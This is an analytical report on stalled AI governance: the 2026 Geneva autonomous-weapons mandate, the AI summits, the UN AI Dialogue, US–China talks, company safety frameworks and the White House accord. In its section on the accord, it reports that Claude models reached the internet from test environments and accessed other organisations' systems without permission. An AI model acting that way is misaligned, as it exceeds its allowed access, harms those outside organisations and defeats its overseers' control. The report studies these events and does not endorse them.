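Because the talks required consensus and Russia had said in September what it would not accept, other governments could endorse a protocol without much risk of having to sign one soon. Some of the 98 might have hesitated if their votes could have started negotiations. China, for example, expressed support or willingness for a new protocol during the conference, but in September it had asked only for a "mutually acceptable" mandate reached by consensus.

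### From a protocol to "an instrument"

Magnus Løvold followed the changes to the draft mandate through the week in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026). He supports a treaty, and his account of the closed sessions relies partly on what delegates said in the corridors, but he quotes the drafts closely enough for readers to compare them.

| Time | Proposed task | Effect of the change |
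|---|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiate a legally binding protocol by 2028 | |
| Thursday evening | "Negotiate" or "consider and formulate"; a "protocol" or an "instrument or instruments" | Puts every important word in dispute |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiate a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" existing law | Makes new rules secondary |
| Friday night | Negotiate a protocol, then an instrument with "the presumption of a protocol", then one with "binding and non-binding elements" | Gives up the commitment to a protocol |
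| Saturday, about 2:00 | "Negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions" | Leaves legal force undecided |
| Saturday, by 3:30 | "Elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" | Drops "negotiate" and any mention of prohibitions |

The parties adopted the last version shortly before 5:00 on Saturday 21 November. It gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. Jurist reports that the group will then recommend whether the text should become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework, and the parties will have to decide that by consensus.

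The majority had wanted a protocol by 2028, and after the week's talks the group is still supposed to finish that year, but nobody has promised that the result will be binding. The mandate also has no fallback rule if the group produces nothing, so the parties would have to agree on another mandate, and Russia or the United States could object to that one too.

The fight over "negotiate" is odd because "elaborate" is not necessarily a weaker word. Russia itself sponsored a 2019 General Assembly resolution that set up a committee "to elaborate a comprehensive international convention" on cybercrime, and the committee's work led to a treaty five years later. The word missing from the Geneva mandate is "protocol", just as "convention" and "legally binding" were missing from the forest mandate of 2000. The majority had already given up "protocol" by 2:00 on Saturday.

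Switzerland's foreign ministry called the outcome "a significant step forward" (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The wording of the group's mandates gives this some support, moving from elaborating "possible measures" in 2021 to formulating "elements of an instrument" in 2023 and elaborating "an instrument" in 2026. In NPR's *Killer robots* (2026), negotiators said the result was better than nothing and showed that UN disarmament talks could still work. But each mandate postponed the question of legal force, and by the end of 2028 governments will have been discussing these weapons for fourteen years.

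### Open refusal and stalling

Much of what happened in Geneva was open refusal. Russia said in September that it saw no case for new restrictions. The United States preferred guidelines and had also opposed wider rules. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*, it voted against a General Assembly resolution on military AI in 2025, after supporting a similar one in 2024. It said the 2025 resolution risked starting down an "unwelcome and unhelpful path" towards global governance. The British group Article 36, which campaigns for a treaty, could therefore predict the outcome more than a year ahead. Its *UK stays mute as France, Germany and 40 more states agree* called a veto by Russia, the United States or others, or their insistence on a non-legal text, "possible (bordering on likely)".

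Diplomats who spoke to the Guardian accused Russia of deliberately filibustering and not working in good faith, but said American delegates were looking for a text that everyone could accept. Bot Mutiny's summary of the article, *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), found no Russian response in it. The diplomats were anonymous and many probably wanted a treaty, so their judgement isn't neutral, but it does fit what the two governments did.

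The strongest evidence that Russia was stalling is how it acted after the majority had made concessions. A government that objected only to binding rules could have accepted the 2:00 text, which left open whether the outcome would be legally binding and required consensus at every later stage. Russia's objection to "prohibitions and restrictions" had some substance, because it had opposed both in September. Its objection to "negotiate" is harder to explain, since the word no longer committed anyone to a treaty.

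The Russian head of delegation reportedly said that Moscow had given no instructions to accept "negotiations" of any kind. This could well be true, because diplomats need approval from their capitals, which would be difficult to get at that hour. But Moscow could have expected the demand for negotiations, since 42 states had made it in September 2025, 50 had repeated it in October 2026, and the conference had been discussing it all week. It had more than a year to give its delegates room to bargain. Lacking instructions also lets a delegation avoid discussing the merits, which is useful whether or not anyone at home intended it.

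Russia's statement of 8 September also fits the stalling pattern. It rejected new rules while calling the convention the best place to discuss them and any other forum "counterproductive". If other governments accept that advice, the talks hold off action elsewhere, which is one of Iklé's side effects. The remark alone proves little, because South Africa gave similar advice and wanted a treaty. It is stronger evidence of stalling in Russia's case because Russia then blocked the agenda and the mandate.

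The American case is less clear. Løvold says the United States worked alongside Russia during the week to weaken the text, and it ended up with a process in which it keeps a veto. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch dismissed an American proposal to take five years to sort out a mandate, saying that governments can negotiate a treaty in 15 months. Five years would be a long delay, since armies are already using these weapons. But the United States said openly that it did not want a binding treaty, offered to do more technical work and accepted the final text. It may have been content to let Russia make the objections, but the evidence doesn't show that it would have blocked the 2:00 version alone.

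Other reluctant governments risked even less. Britain welcomed the September report and asked for a mandate with "broad support", without saying whether it should be a mandate to negotiate. As long as Russia keeps objecting, nobody can tell whether a government in that position is undecided or prefers no treaty and is glad that Russia is taking the blame.

### What the talks produced and what armies deployed

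In 2014 governments could not agree on what they were discussing. By September 2026 all the parties, including Russia and the United States, had accepted a description of a lethal autonomous weapon, a statement that human judgement and control are needed to comply with the law, and measures on responsibility and risk. Even without a treaty, defence ministries can use these texts when they write their own rules, and critics can cite them against governments that ignore them. As with the work on troop counting in Vienna, the texts may also help later negotiators draft faster.

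None of this bound any army while the technology was spreading. Semi-autonomous weapons, which can find and attack targets with varying degrees of human involvement, were in use in Ukraine and Sudan. "These are not weapons of the future," Brazil's delegate told the conference. Israel had used AI extensively in Gaza. The Post reported that American forces used a chatbot made by Anthropic to help identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war with Iran.

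Some of these examples fall outside the group's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon. When a system suggests targets for an officer to approve, a person still intervenes, at least formally. A protocol on autonomous weapons might therefore have had little effect on the targeting in Iran. But the examples do show that armies are quickly handing parts of the decision to machines, which leaves more for a future rule to undo.

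Meanwhile, governments were making their own policies. The Pentagon's 2023 directive requires appropriate levels of human judgement over the use of force. President Trump ordered a revision in June 2026, and the Pentagon had not released the new version by late September. A national directive can be stricter than a weak treaty, but the government that issues it can rewrite it on its own.

### Proposals to go elsewhere

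The International Committee of the Red Cross said it regretted the failure to agree on a clear mandate, and repeated its call for binding rules. The committee and the UN secretary-general had earlier asked governments to negotiate a treaty by 2026. Løvold concluded that states serious about protecting people from AI weapons "will now have to pursue them elsewhere", as governments did with the landmine and cluster munition treaties, which were made outside the convention.

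The UN General Assembly is the most obvious alternative, because it decides by vote and includes countries such as Egypt that are not parties to the convention. In December 2024 it voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, to hold consultations on autonomous weapons in New York. A majority in the Assembly could open treaty negotiations without Russian or American consent, although neither country would have to join the treaty.

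In September, Panama had pointed to a route within the convention. Under Article 8, a majority of the parties can have a conference called on a new protocol. A veto could then no longer stop negotiations from starting, but the conference would have to adopt the protocol in the same way as the original convention, which governments adopted by consensus.

Treaty supporters would first have to agree among themselves to leave the Geneva talks. South Africa wanted negotiations but warned against holding them anywhere else, and Switzerland said it wanted a legally binding instrument within the convention. The new mandate gives both a reason to wait until the end of 2028.

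## AI summits, the UN dialogue and the US–China talks

The expert group on autonomous weapons has a mandate to draft an instrument. Governments have given no such mandate to the three main sets of talks on civilian AI and frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). These are a series of international summits, a yearly United Nations dialogue, and occasional meetings between the United States and China. The talks are not meant to produce binding rules, so a government that wants none has little need to obstruct them. It could still stall by claiming to support rules it would never accept, or by using the talks as a reason for others to wait.

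### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park, in November 2023. The signatories of its declaration, including the United States and China, warned that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm and promised to study the risks together. A smaller group of governments and companies, which did not include China, also agreed that public bodies would help test new models before release.

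| Summit | Main promise by governments | Signed | Took part but did not sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Identify shared risks and cooperate; no deadline | 28 countries and the EU | |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Develop proposals on risk thresholds before the next summit | 27 countries and the EU | China |
| Paris, February 2025 | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable; no deadline | About 60 countries, including China | United States, Britain |
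| New Delhi, February 2026 | Cooperate voluntarily on access and trustworthy AI; no deadline | More than 80 countries, including the United States and China | |

The Seoul promise was the only one with a date. Governments meant to have proposals for risk thresholds ready to discuss before they met in France. A risk threshold is a level of danger beyond which a model would be unacceptable without further safeguards. The Paris declaration contained no thresholds, and no government faced any consequence for that.

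There are innocent explanations for the lapse. There was no agreed way to measure the risks, France had planned a broader summit, and the American government had changed three weeks before the summit opened. Vice President JD Vance told the delegates in Paris that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities, not its safety.

The United States and Britain both declined to sign the Paris declaration, but they gave different reasons. Vance attacked excessive regulation. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security, so it was partly objecting to what the declaration left out. As with Tuvalu's objection at Copenhagen, a refusal to sign does not show that a government opposes rules.

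American officials had not yet explicitly rejected global governance of AI when they declined to sign the Paris text, according to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*. That September, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance" of the technology. He repeated the point in New Delhi five months later, and his government then signed the summit's declaration. It could do both because the declaration relied on voluntary measures, so signing it is very weak evidence of whether a government would ever accept binding rules.

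Britain's position is less clear. Its government took office in 2024 promising to regulate AI but has instead concentrated on attracting American investment, according to *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026). Its priorities may have changed, so this is only weak evidence that the promise was insincere. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

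### The Seoul safety frameworks

The companies' promises at Seoul are easier to check because they had named signatories, a specific task and a deadline. Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by the Paris summit explaining how it would assess severe risks, what level of risk it would consider intolerable, and how it would stay below that level. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the model's risks below that level.

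METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve published frameworks in March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, and still twelve that December (*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, 2025).

| When the company first published | Companies |
|---|---|
| Before the Seoul summit | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind |
| Later in 2024 | Magic, Naver |
| February 2025, as the deadline arrived | Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, xAI (a draft) |
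| In METR's count by March 2025 | Nvidia |
| Not in METR's count by December 2025 | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |

The deadline seems to have had some effect, since six companies published frameworks within days of it. The promise to publish required almost no extra work from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, because they already had frameworks. The eight companies that had not published one faced no penalty. Some of them may have thought a framework pointless because they were not building models near the frontier, but they had signed a commitment to publish one.

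xAI was late in a different way. Its draft applied only to future models, and the company said it would publish a revised version within three months. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, pointed out in May 2025 that this deadline had passed. xAI published the final version in August.

The frameworks also vary considerably in what they commit companies to. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria, drawn largely from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent. A company that matched the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent, so much of the shortfall came from companies not doing what a competitor had already shown to be feasible. The criteria are demanding, however, and a low score does not mean a company broke its Seoul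 promise.

Google released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March 2025 but published safety information only weeks later. In an open letter that August, sixty British members of parliament said this violated Google's commitment to be open about testing. Google replied that it was keeping its public commitments. The text of the commitment does not appoint anyone to decide whether a company has broken it.

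Companies have also rewritten their safety frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI said it might relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise not to train a more capable model unless it already had adequate protections. It argued, among other things, that stopping would achieve little while its competitors carried on.

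This argument describes a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each company would accept restraint if the others did too. A company may well make it sincerely, but one in Deadlock could also use it as a respectable reason to loosen its rules. A sincere company should want a law that also binds its competitors, so a company's lobbying on such laws is better evidence of its preferences than its framework is.

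### A mandate to discuss

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and a scientific panel on 26 August 2025. According to the Assembly's record, it adopted the resolution without a vote, so the United States allowed it to pass a month before Kratsios rejected global governance of AI.

The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) sets up the UN's AI Dialogue as "a platform to discuss international cooperation" and share best practices. The Dialogue may meet for up to two days a year. Two co-chairs choose the main topics and afterwards write a summary that governments do not have to endorse. The resolution does not mention negotiations or a treaty, and it gives the Dialogue no power to make recommendations. UN staff must support the Dialogue within existing budgets.

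The scientific panel has 40 members who serve for three years in a personal capacity. Its annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but cannot tell governments what to do about it.

The Dialogue is also barred from discussing military AI. A June 2025 draft of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025) mentioned only in passing that the earlier agreement behind the Dialogue concerned the non-military domain. By July the draft explicitly limited the panel and the Dialogue to that domain, and the final resolution kept this wording. CSIS takes the exclusion to mean that states prefer to discuss military AI in separate security forums. The Geneva group on autonomous weapons is one such forum.

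The forest mandate of 2000 mentioned a legal framework and set a date for considering one. The AI resolution offers less, but it is also less misleading. The Dialogue can hardly hide a failure to agree on a treaty, because nobody has claimed to be negotiating one, although critics could call it an empty institution in Dimitrov's sense.

The co-chairs of the Dialogue's second session must consult governments to "agree on common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. These understandings will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 UN agreement that led to the Dialogue. The review will take place during the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027, when the Assembly "may" also decide whether the Dialogue and the panel continue.

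### The first session, July 2026

Delegations from 163 countries attended the first session of the UN dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. The co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, had spent six months collecting more than 1,500 written submissions. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that governments ranked help with building AI capacity first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

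The session's main product was the co-chairs' summary, which listed four areas of "emerging convergence", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. In brief, these were that AI brings opportunities and risks, that poorer countries lack the means to develop and govern it, that human rights and children need protection, and that nobody can govern AI alone. A government could agree with all four without changing any policy.

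The panel's preliminary report warned that by the time the evidence of a danger is clear, it may be too late to act. It also found that the capacity of AI agents to carry out software tasks was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling them lagged behind. At that rate, the capacity would multiply by about 2.7 to 5.7 in the ten months between the first session and the second. The panel's chairs, Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought doing so would politicise its evidence.

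Supporters see the Dialogue as groundwork. Camelli and de Mooij (2026), in *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, argued before the session that the UN must lead on AI and that the Dialogue should be designed to produce action. Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) identifies modest technical work as the most promising path, such as shared terms, comparable risk categories and compatible incident reports. Costa Rica suggested in Geneva that countries could have a minimum version ready by 2027. This work could matter later, because governments that define an "AI incident" differently will struggle to write a rule about reporting one. Chatham House accepts that none of it can bind the United States or China.

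Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, answer that researchers and campaigners have already documented many of the harms, and that the difficulty now is getting anyone to act on them. They want the Dialogue to separate well-established harms from questions that need more debate, and to press for disclosure duties and enforceable limits to address those harms. This would stop governments from using the open questions as a reason to delay action on established harms. But the Dialogue has no authority to impose such duties, so the General Assembly would first have to rewrite the Dialogue's mandate.

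Komaitis (2026), in *The Internet Had a North Star*, calls the session "far from a failure" but thinks governments agree that AI needs governing without agreeing on the purpose. He also notes that delegates gave little attention to surveillance, military uses and the power of large companies. If he is right that governments lack a common aim, the Dialogue is slow because of real disagreement, and a stronger mandate would not have helped much.

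The American position was at least clear, since the United States has never claimed to want the UN to govern AI. Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth. The United States took part only at working level, though Aneja and Gupta go too far in describing it as absent.

China's support is harder to assess. Its diplomats call for global rules made through the UN, and CSIS points out that this lets Beijing win influence among developing countries and weaken American leadership. Both would be side effects in Iklé's sense, since China could gain them without any agreement. Wilkinson and colleagues say that China cannot accept inspections that would give outsiders access to confidential models and training processes. Binding limits on frontier models would be hard to verify without that kind of access.

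China can therefore praise global governance at little risk while the United States refuses it, just as some governments in Geneva could endorse a weapons protocol that they expected Russia to block. The praise may still be sincere. China has taken a similar line since Bletchley, and it may want rules on access to technology more than limits on models. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to set up a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and which would probably be based in Shanghai. Its founding rules should give a better idea of how much obligation Beijing will accept.

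The Dialogue's second session will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, co-chaired by Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea. Tanner and colleagues describe a meeting where participants noted that the panel has a three-year term, while only this one further session of the Dialogue is guaranteed. Anyone using the talks to stall would normally want them to continue indefinitely, so the short mandate gives supporters an opening to ask for a stronger one. It also lets opponents end the Dialogue by declining to renew the mandate.

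### What Washington and Beijing wrote down

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. The newsletter Geopolitechs called the meeting a "dialogue for the sake of dialogue", but also a success given how bad relations were. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The foreign ministry's North America department led China's delegation, which also included officials from the science and industry ministries and the internet regulator. The foreign ministry's arms control department normally handles negotiations on global AI governance, so Beijing may have seen the talks mainly as part of managing relations with the United States.

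Both sides said they wanted to continue, but the next dialogue took more than two years to arrange. At a summit in May 2026, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to launch it, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They met again in Washington that September and in Shenzhen in November. The table separates officials' remarks from what the governments put in writing.

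| Meeting | What officials said | What the governments wrote down |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | The talks were constructive and should continue | No joint statement |
| Washington, September 2026 | Xi urged safeguards; Trump resisted new curbs | Separate lists recording a regular dialogue and a channel for AI incidents |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to the US Treasury secretary | China's account contains a call by Xi to keep AI under human control |

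The US and Chinese lists from September match closely. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes a White House fact sheet that gives the dialogue's purpose as "to exchange views on risks and benefits". Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) uses almost the same words. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese list still calls it AI.

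Neither list includes a commitment to limit AI. The incident channel is the most concrete result, but Berkowitz (2026) notes that nobody has explained which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other (*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). Under the agreement as described so far, a government could stay silent about a serious accident without clearly breaking it.

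Before the Shenzhen meeting, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On 20 November, after returning, he told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In Xinhua's account, Xi himself made the statement about human control, and he was speaking about AI in general. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

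The two governments have written down an understanding of this kind before. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included that statement in their accounts of the meeting. The commitment was voluntary and much narrower than Bessent's version, but each government could quote the other's words. The broader version depends on one official's description in a television interview.

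The American side has openly stated its reservations about AI regulation. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". At home, the administration preferred voluntary commitments, such as the accord that AI companies signed at the White House a few days after Xi's visit. In Shenzhen, Trump again warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

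China sounded keener on safeguards in public, but anonymous sources cited by Quartz (2026) said it had asked for technical engagement on AI rather than political talks. That request could reflect a wish to avoid commitments or a wish for useful results. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend this kind of engagement, a "modest, non-negotiated exchange" of technical practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks. They would exclude export controls, where the two sides are furthest apart.

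Their advice makes sense if the two governments are in Deadlock over limits on their most advanced models but not over everything. Wilkinson and colleagues think they are in Deadlock over those limits, because the United States does not want to constrain its own industry by treaty and China will not open its models to inspection. Both would still gain from a warning about an AI system that had escaped control or attacked the other's networks. A defined duty to report such incidents would therefore be a fair test of how much either government is willing to commit to.

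### The call for red lines by the end of 2026

On 22 September 2025, as world leaders gathered for the UN General Assembly, more than 200 scientists, politicians and other public figures asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international "red lines" for AI. These would be uses or behaviours of AI that governments prohibit everywhere, with strong enforcement. Ressa announced the call at the UN, and Bengio signed it. The call included examples, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons, but left the choice of red lines to governments.

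Kratsios gave the American answer two days later in his speech to the Security Council, where he dismissed worries about existential risk as an "ideological fixation".

By early December 2026, none of the three sets of talks had produced red lines or opened negotiations on them. The UN panel that Ressa and Bengio now chair is not allowed to prescribe policy, and the Dialogue's next session falls four months after the deadline. The call had no fallback rule and could not have had one, because it came from people with no power over the governments they were addressing. Fifteen months was also very little time to negotiate a treaty that nobody had started drafting.

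Wilkinson and colleagues expect little binding agreement before an AI disaster, because the governments that matter most still see little harm in doing nothing. But they want governments to work out red lines in advance, in treaty texts that could be adopted quickly after a disaster. They cite the Chernobyl nuclear accident, which the Soviet Union at first kept from its neighbours. Five months later, governments adopted a convention requiring states to report nuclear accidents that could affect other countries.

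## Voluntary commitments and stalled bills in the United States

A company that fears a new law can sometimes prevent it by doing part of what the law would require. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) explain the economics in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*. Organising and lobbying for a law is expensive, so people who want one will do it only if the law would improve matters enough to justify the expense. Companies can therefore regulate themselves just enough that lobbying for a law no longer seems worthwhile.

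### How much self-regulation is enough

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a law would give the public safeguards worth 8 and that campaigning for it would cost its supporters 3. The companies would pay 8 to comply and another 2 to fight the campaign.

| What the companies volunteer | What the law would add | Does the public campaign? | Public's net gain | Companies' cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
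| Nothing | 8 | Yes | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Safeguards worth 4 | 4 | Yes | 8 − 3 = 5 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| Safeguards worth 5 | 3 | No | 5 | 5 |

If the companies volunteer safeguards worth 5, the law would add only 3, which is what the campaign costs, so nobody campaigns. The companies save half of what the law would have cost them, and the public does as well as if it had won the law after paying for the campaign. The working-paper version of *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* gives conditions under which self-regulation makes some people better off and nobody worse off, once the costs of influencing policy are included.

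How much companies need to offer depends on how likely a law is to pass. If supporters thought a campaign had only an even chance of success, companies could stop it by volunteering safeguards worth 2. The law would then add 6, so the expected gain from campaigning would be only 3. Anything that makes a law harder to pass therefore reduces what companies need to offer, and the public ends up with less.

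The economists tested their theory on releases of toxic chemicals. They took growing membership of conservation groups as a sign that regulation was more likely, and found that companies cut their releases where membership grew. Membership could also reflect other pressures, such as customers who care about pollution. American factories had to report these releases by law, so campaigners could see what each company had done. AI companies' safety measures are much harder for outsiders to assess.

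Lyon applied the theory to the chemical industry in *Green Firms Bearing Gifts* (*Regulation*, 2003). After a gas leak at Union Carbide's plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands, the American industry's trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to follow. Lyon says one of its main aims was to forestall "excessive government intervention". He thought this kind of self-regulation was unlikely to harm the public, since campaigners keep the money they have saved and can use it later if the companies do too little.

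That reassurance is weaker for AI. Campaigners would have to notice that the companies were doing too little, and by then a law may be harder to pass because a growing industry has more to spend on opposing it.

### When voluntary steps lead to law

Voluntary action can also make a law more likely. In 1987 governments agreed under the Montreal Protocol to halve production of CFCs, chemicals that damage the ozone layer, by 1999. The next year DuPont, the largest producer, volunteered to stop making them altogether by that date. In 1990 governments tightened the protocol to phase out production by 2000, and many observers gave some of the credit to DuPont's decision, which had shown regulators that substitutes were feasible. DuPont also led its competitors in developing the substitutes, so it stood to gain from a ban.

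Lyon sees a great difference between the chemical companies, which acted together to protect themselves from regulation, and DuPont, which acted alone and could profit from stricter rules. A voluntary promise is therefore more likely to lead to a law if some of the companies making it would benefit from that law.

Lawyers call non-binding standards "soft law". The Federation of American Scientists' *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* argues that such standards can become binding rules for AI, but warns that treating them as permanent would leave "a decade of voluntary commitments and no enforceable accountability".

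In July 2023 seven companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, voluntarily promised the Biden White House that they would test their models before release, partly with outside experts. Eight more companies, including Nvidia, joined that September. The companies intended to keep these promises until regulation covered the same subjects. In October President Biden made part of the voluntary programme binding by ordering developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. But he did this through an executive order, which the next president could cancel without Congress, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

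### The White House accord of September 2026

By September 2026, AI companies had reason to expect new demands for a law. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and accessed other organisations' systems without permission. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed incidents. In mid-September, company leaders warned of the dangers and called for regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was the most prominent person asking the industry to slow down.

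Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported on 15 September that neither party in Congress had agreed on a plan to respond. Trump had called the issue a "hoax". Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House of Representatives, said of the companies, "They can self-police, they can self-regulate."

Two weeks later Trump and Johnson met more than a dozen technology executives at the White House. Six of the executives signed a short document with the president on 29 September, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI, which later statements list as SpaceX. They agreed to set up four layers of oversight:

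1. Each company monitors its models during training and use. It checks what they can do, whether they behave as intended, and whether they create cyber, biological or chemical risks. It should also prevent them from hacking into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
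4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The structure is sensible, and a company that followed it seriously would probably catch some failures it would otherwise miss. But each company appoints the people who do the checking, including the outside auditor. Publicly traded companies also hire their own financial auditors, but the law sets those auditors' duties and a regulator can punish them for bad work. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objects that the AI companies are free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

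*Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) reported that, before the accord's release, Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short. The White House announced no means of enforcing the accord, and Trump called it "morally binding", so it is a voluntary commitment in the sense used here. The Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive consumers, might in theory treat a broken public promise as deception. But *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* (Duball) noted that Trump left the commission out when he listed the agencies that would deal with bad actors.

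According to the accord, it may eventually "make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". This is even weaker than the forest mandate of 2000, which gave a named body five years to consider a legal framework. The accord doesn't require anyone to consider codification, and it sets no date by which its signatories must decide whether voluntary oversight has worked.

People who attended or supported the meeting disagreed about what the accord was for. Amodei and Zuckerberg both called it "a start". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, described David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, as treating it as "mission accomplished". An executive can call a voluntary promise a start without committing to anything further, so the remark is little evidence of whether either company wants a law to follow.

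Writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) gives a friendlier assessment of the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*. He sees it as a path towards an industry standard and in many ways a positive step, though it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. A common standard could be useful even without a law, because customers and insurers might start to demand it.

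The accord fits part of Maxwell and colleagues' theory, because the companies promised more when public concern was growing. But a sincere company would also have responded to the summer's incidents, so the timing alone doesn't show that the companies meant to prevent a law. Huang's comment that the developers were "moving together as one" makes the accord look more like Responsible Care than DuPont's decision.

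Lyon distinguished between voluntary programmes that an industry starts because it fears regulation and those that a government sponsors, which in the United States tend to appear when there is no serious threat of regulation. In 2003 he described the Bush administration as pressing companies for voluntary climate pledges that would reduce the demand for mandatory rules. Trump opposed new AI rules both before and after the meeting, so the accord may have helped him resist a law at least as much as it helped the companies avoid one.

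Lyon also warned that such programmes encourage companies to fight legislation. A company has more reason to spend money defeating a bill if it expects a voluntary programme to follow the bill's failure.

### Senator Cruz's objection

On the day of the White House meeting, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass a bill creating an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department. He requested unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without debate or a recorded vote if no senator objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, objected.

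Any one senator could block that request, just as any country can block a decision under a consensus rule. But an objection doesn't defeat the bill. Its supporters can still take it through a committee and a vote, although most bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, and the majority leader largely controls which ones reach the floor.

Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes what the bill would have required. The bill and the accord cover some of the same subjects, but the bill would have given the board powers that the accord gives to no one outside the companies.

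| Subject | The accord | Warner's bill |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Companies meet regularly to develop them | The board sets enforceable technical standards |
| Outside checks | An auditor assesses each company's controls | The board gets access to new models at least 45 days before release |
| Problems and incidents | Internal teams and auditors report to a board committee of the company | Companies report within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security |
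| Failure to comply | No penalty | A breach of an enforceable standard |

Cruz objected that the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. He said Congress should not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner". He was working on his own bill about catastrophic risk with John Thune, the Republican majority leader, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

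The complaint about haste was reasonable. Warner's bill did not yet have a number, and passing it by unanimous consent would have created a new regulator without giving senators a chance to propose changes. Senators often make such requests to force an opponent to object in public. Warner may well have wanted that, five weeks before the midterm elections, though he said he had "pared down" the bill as far as possible.

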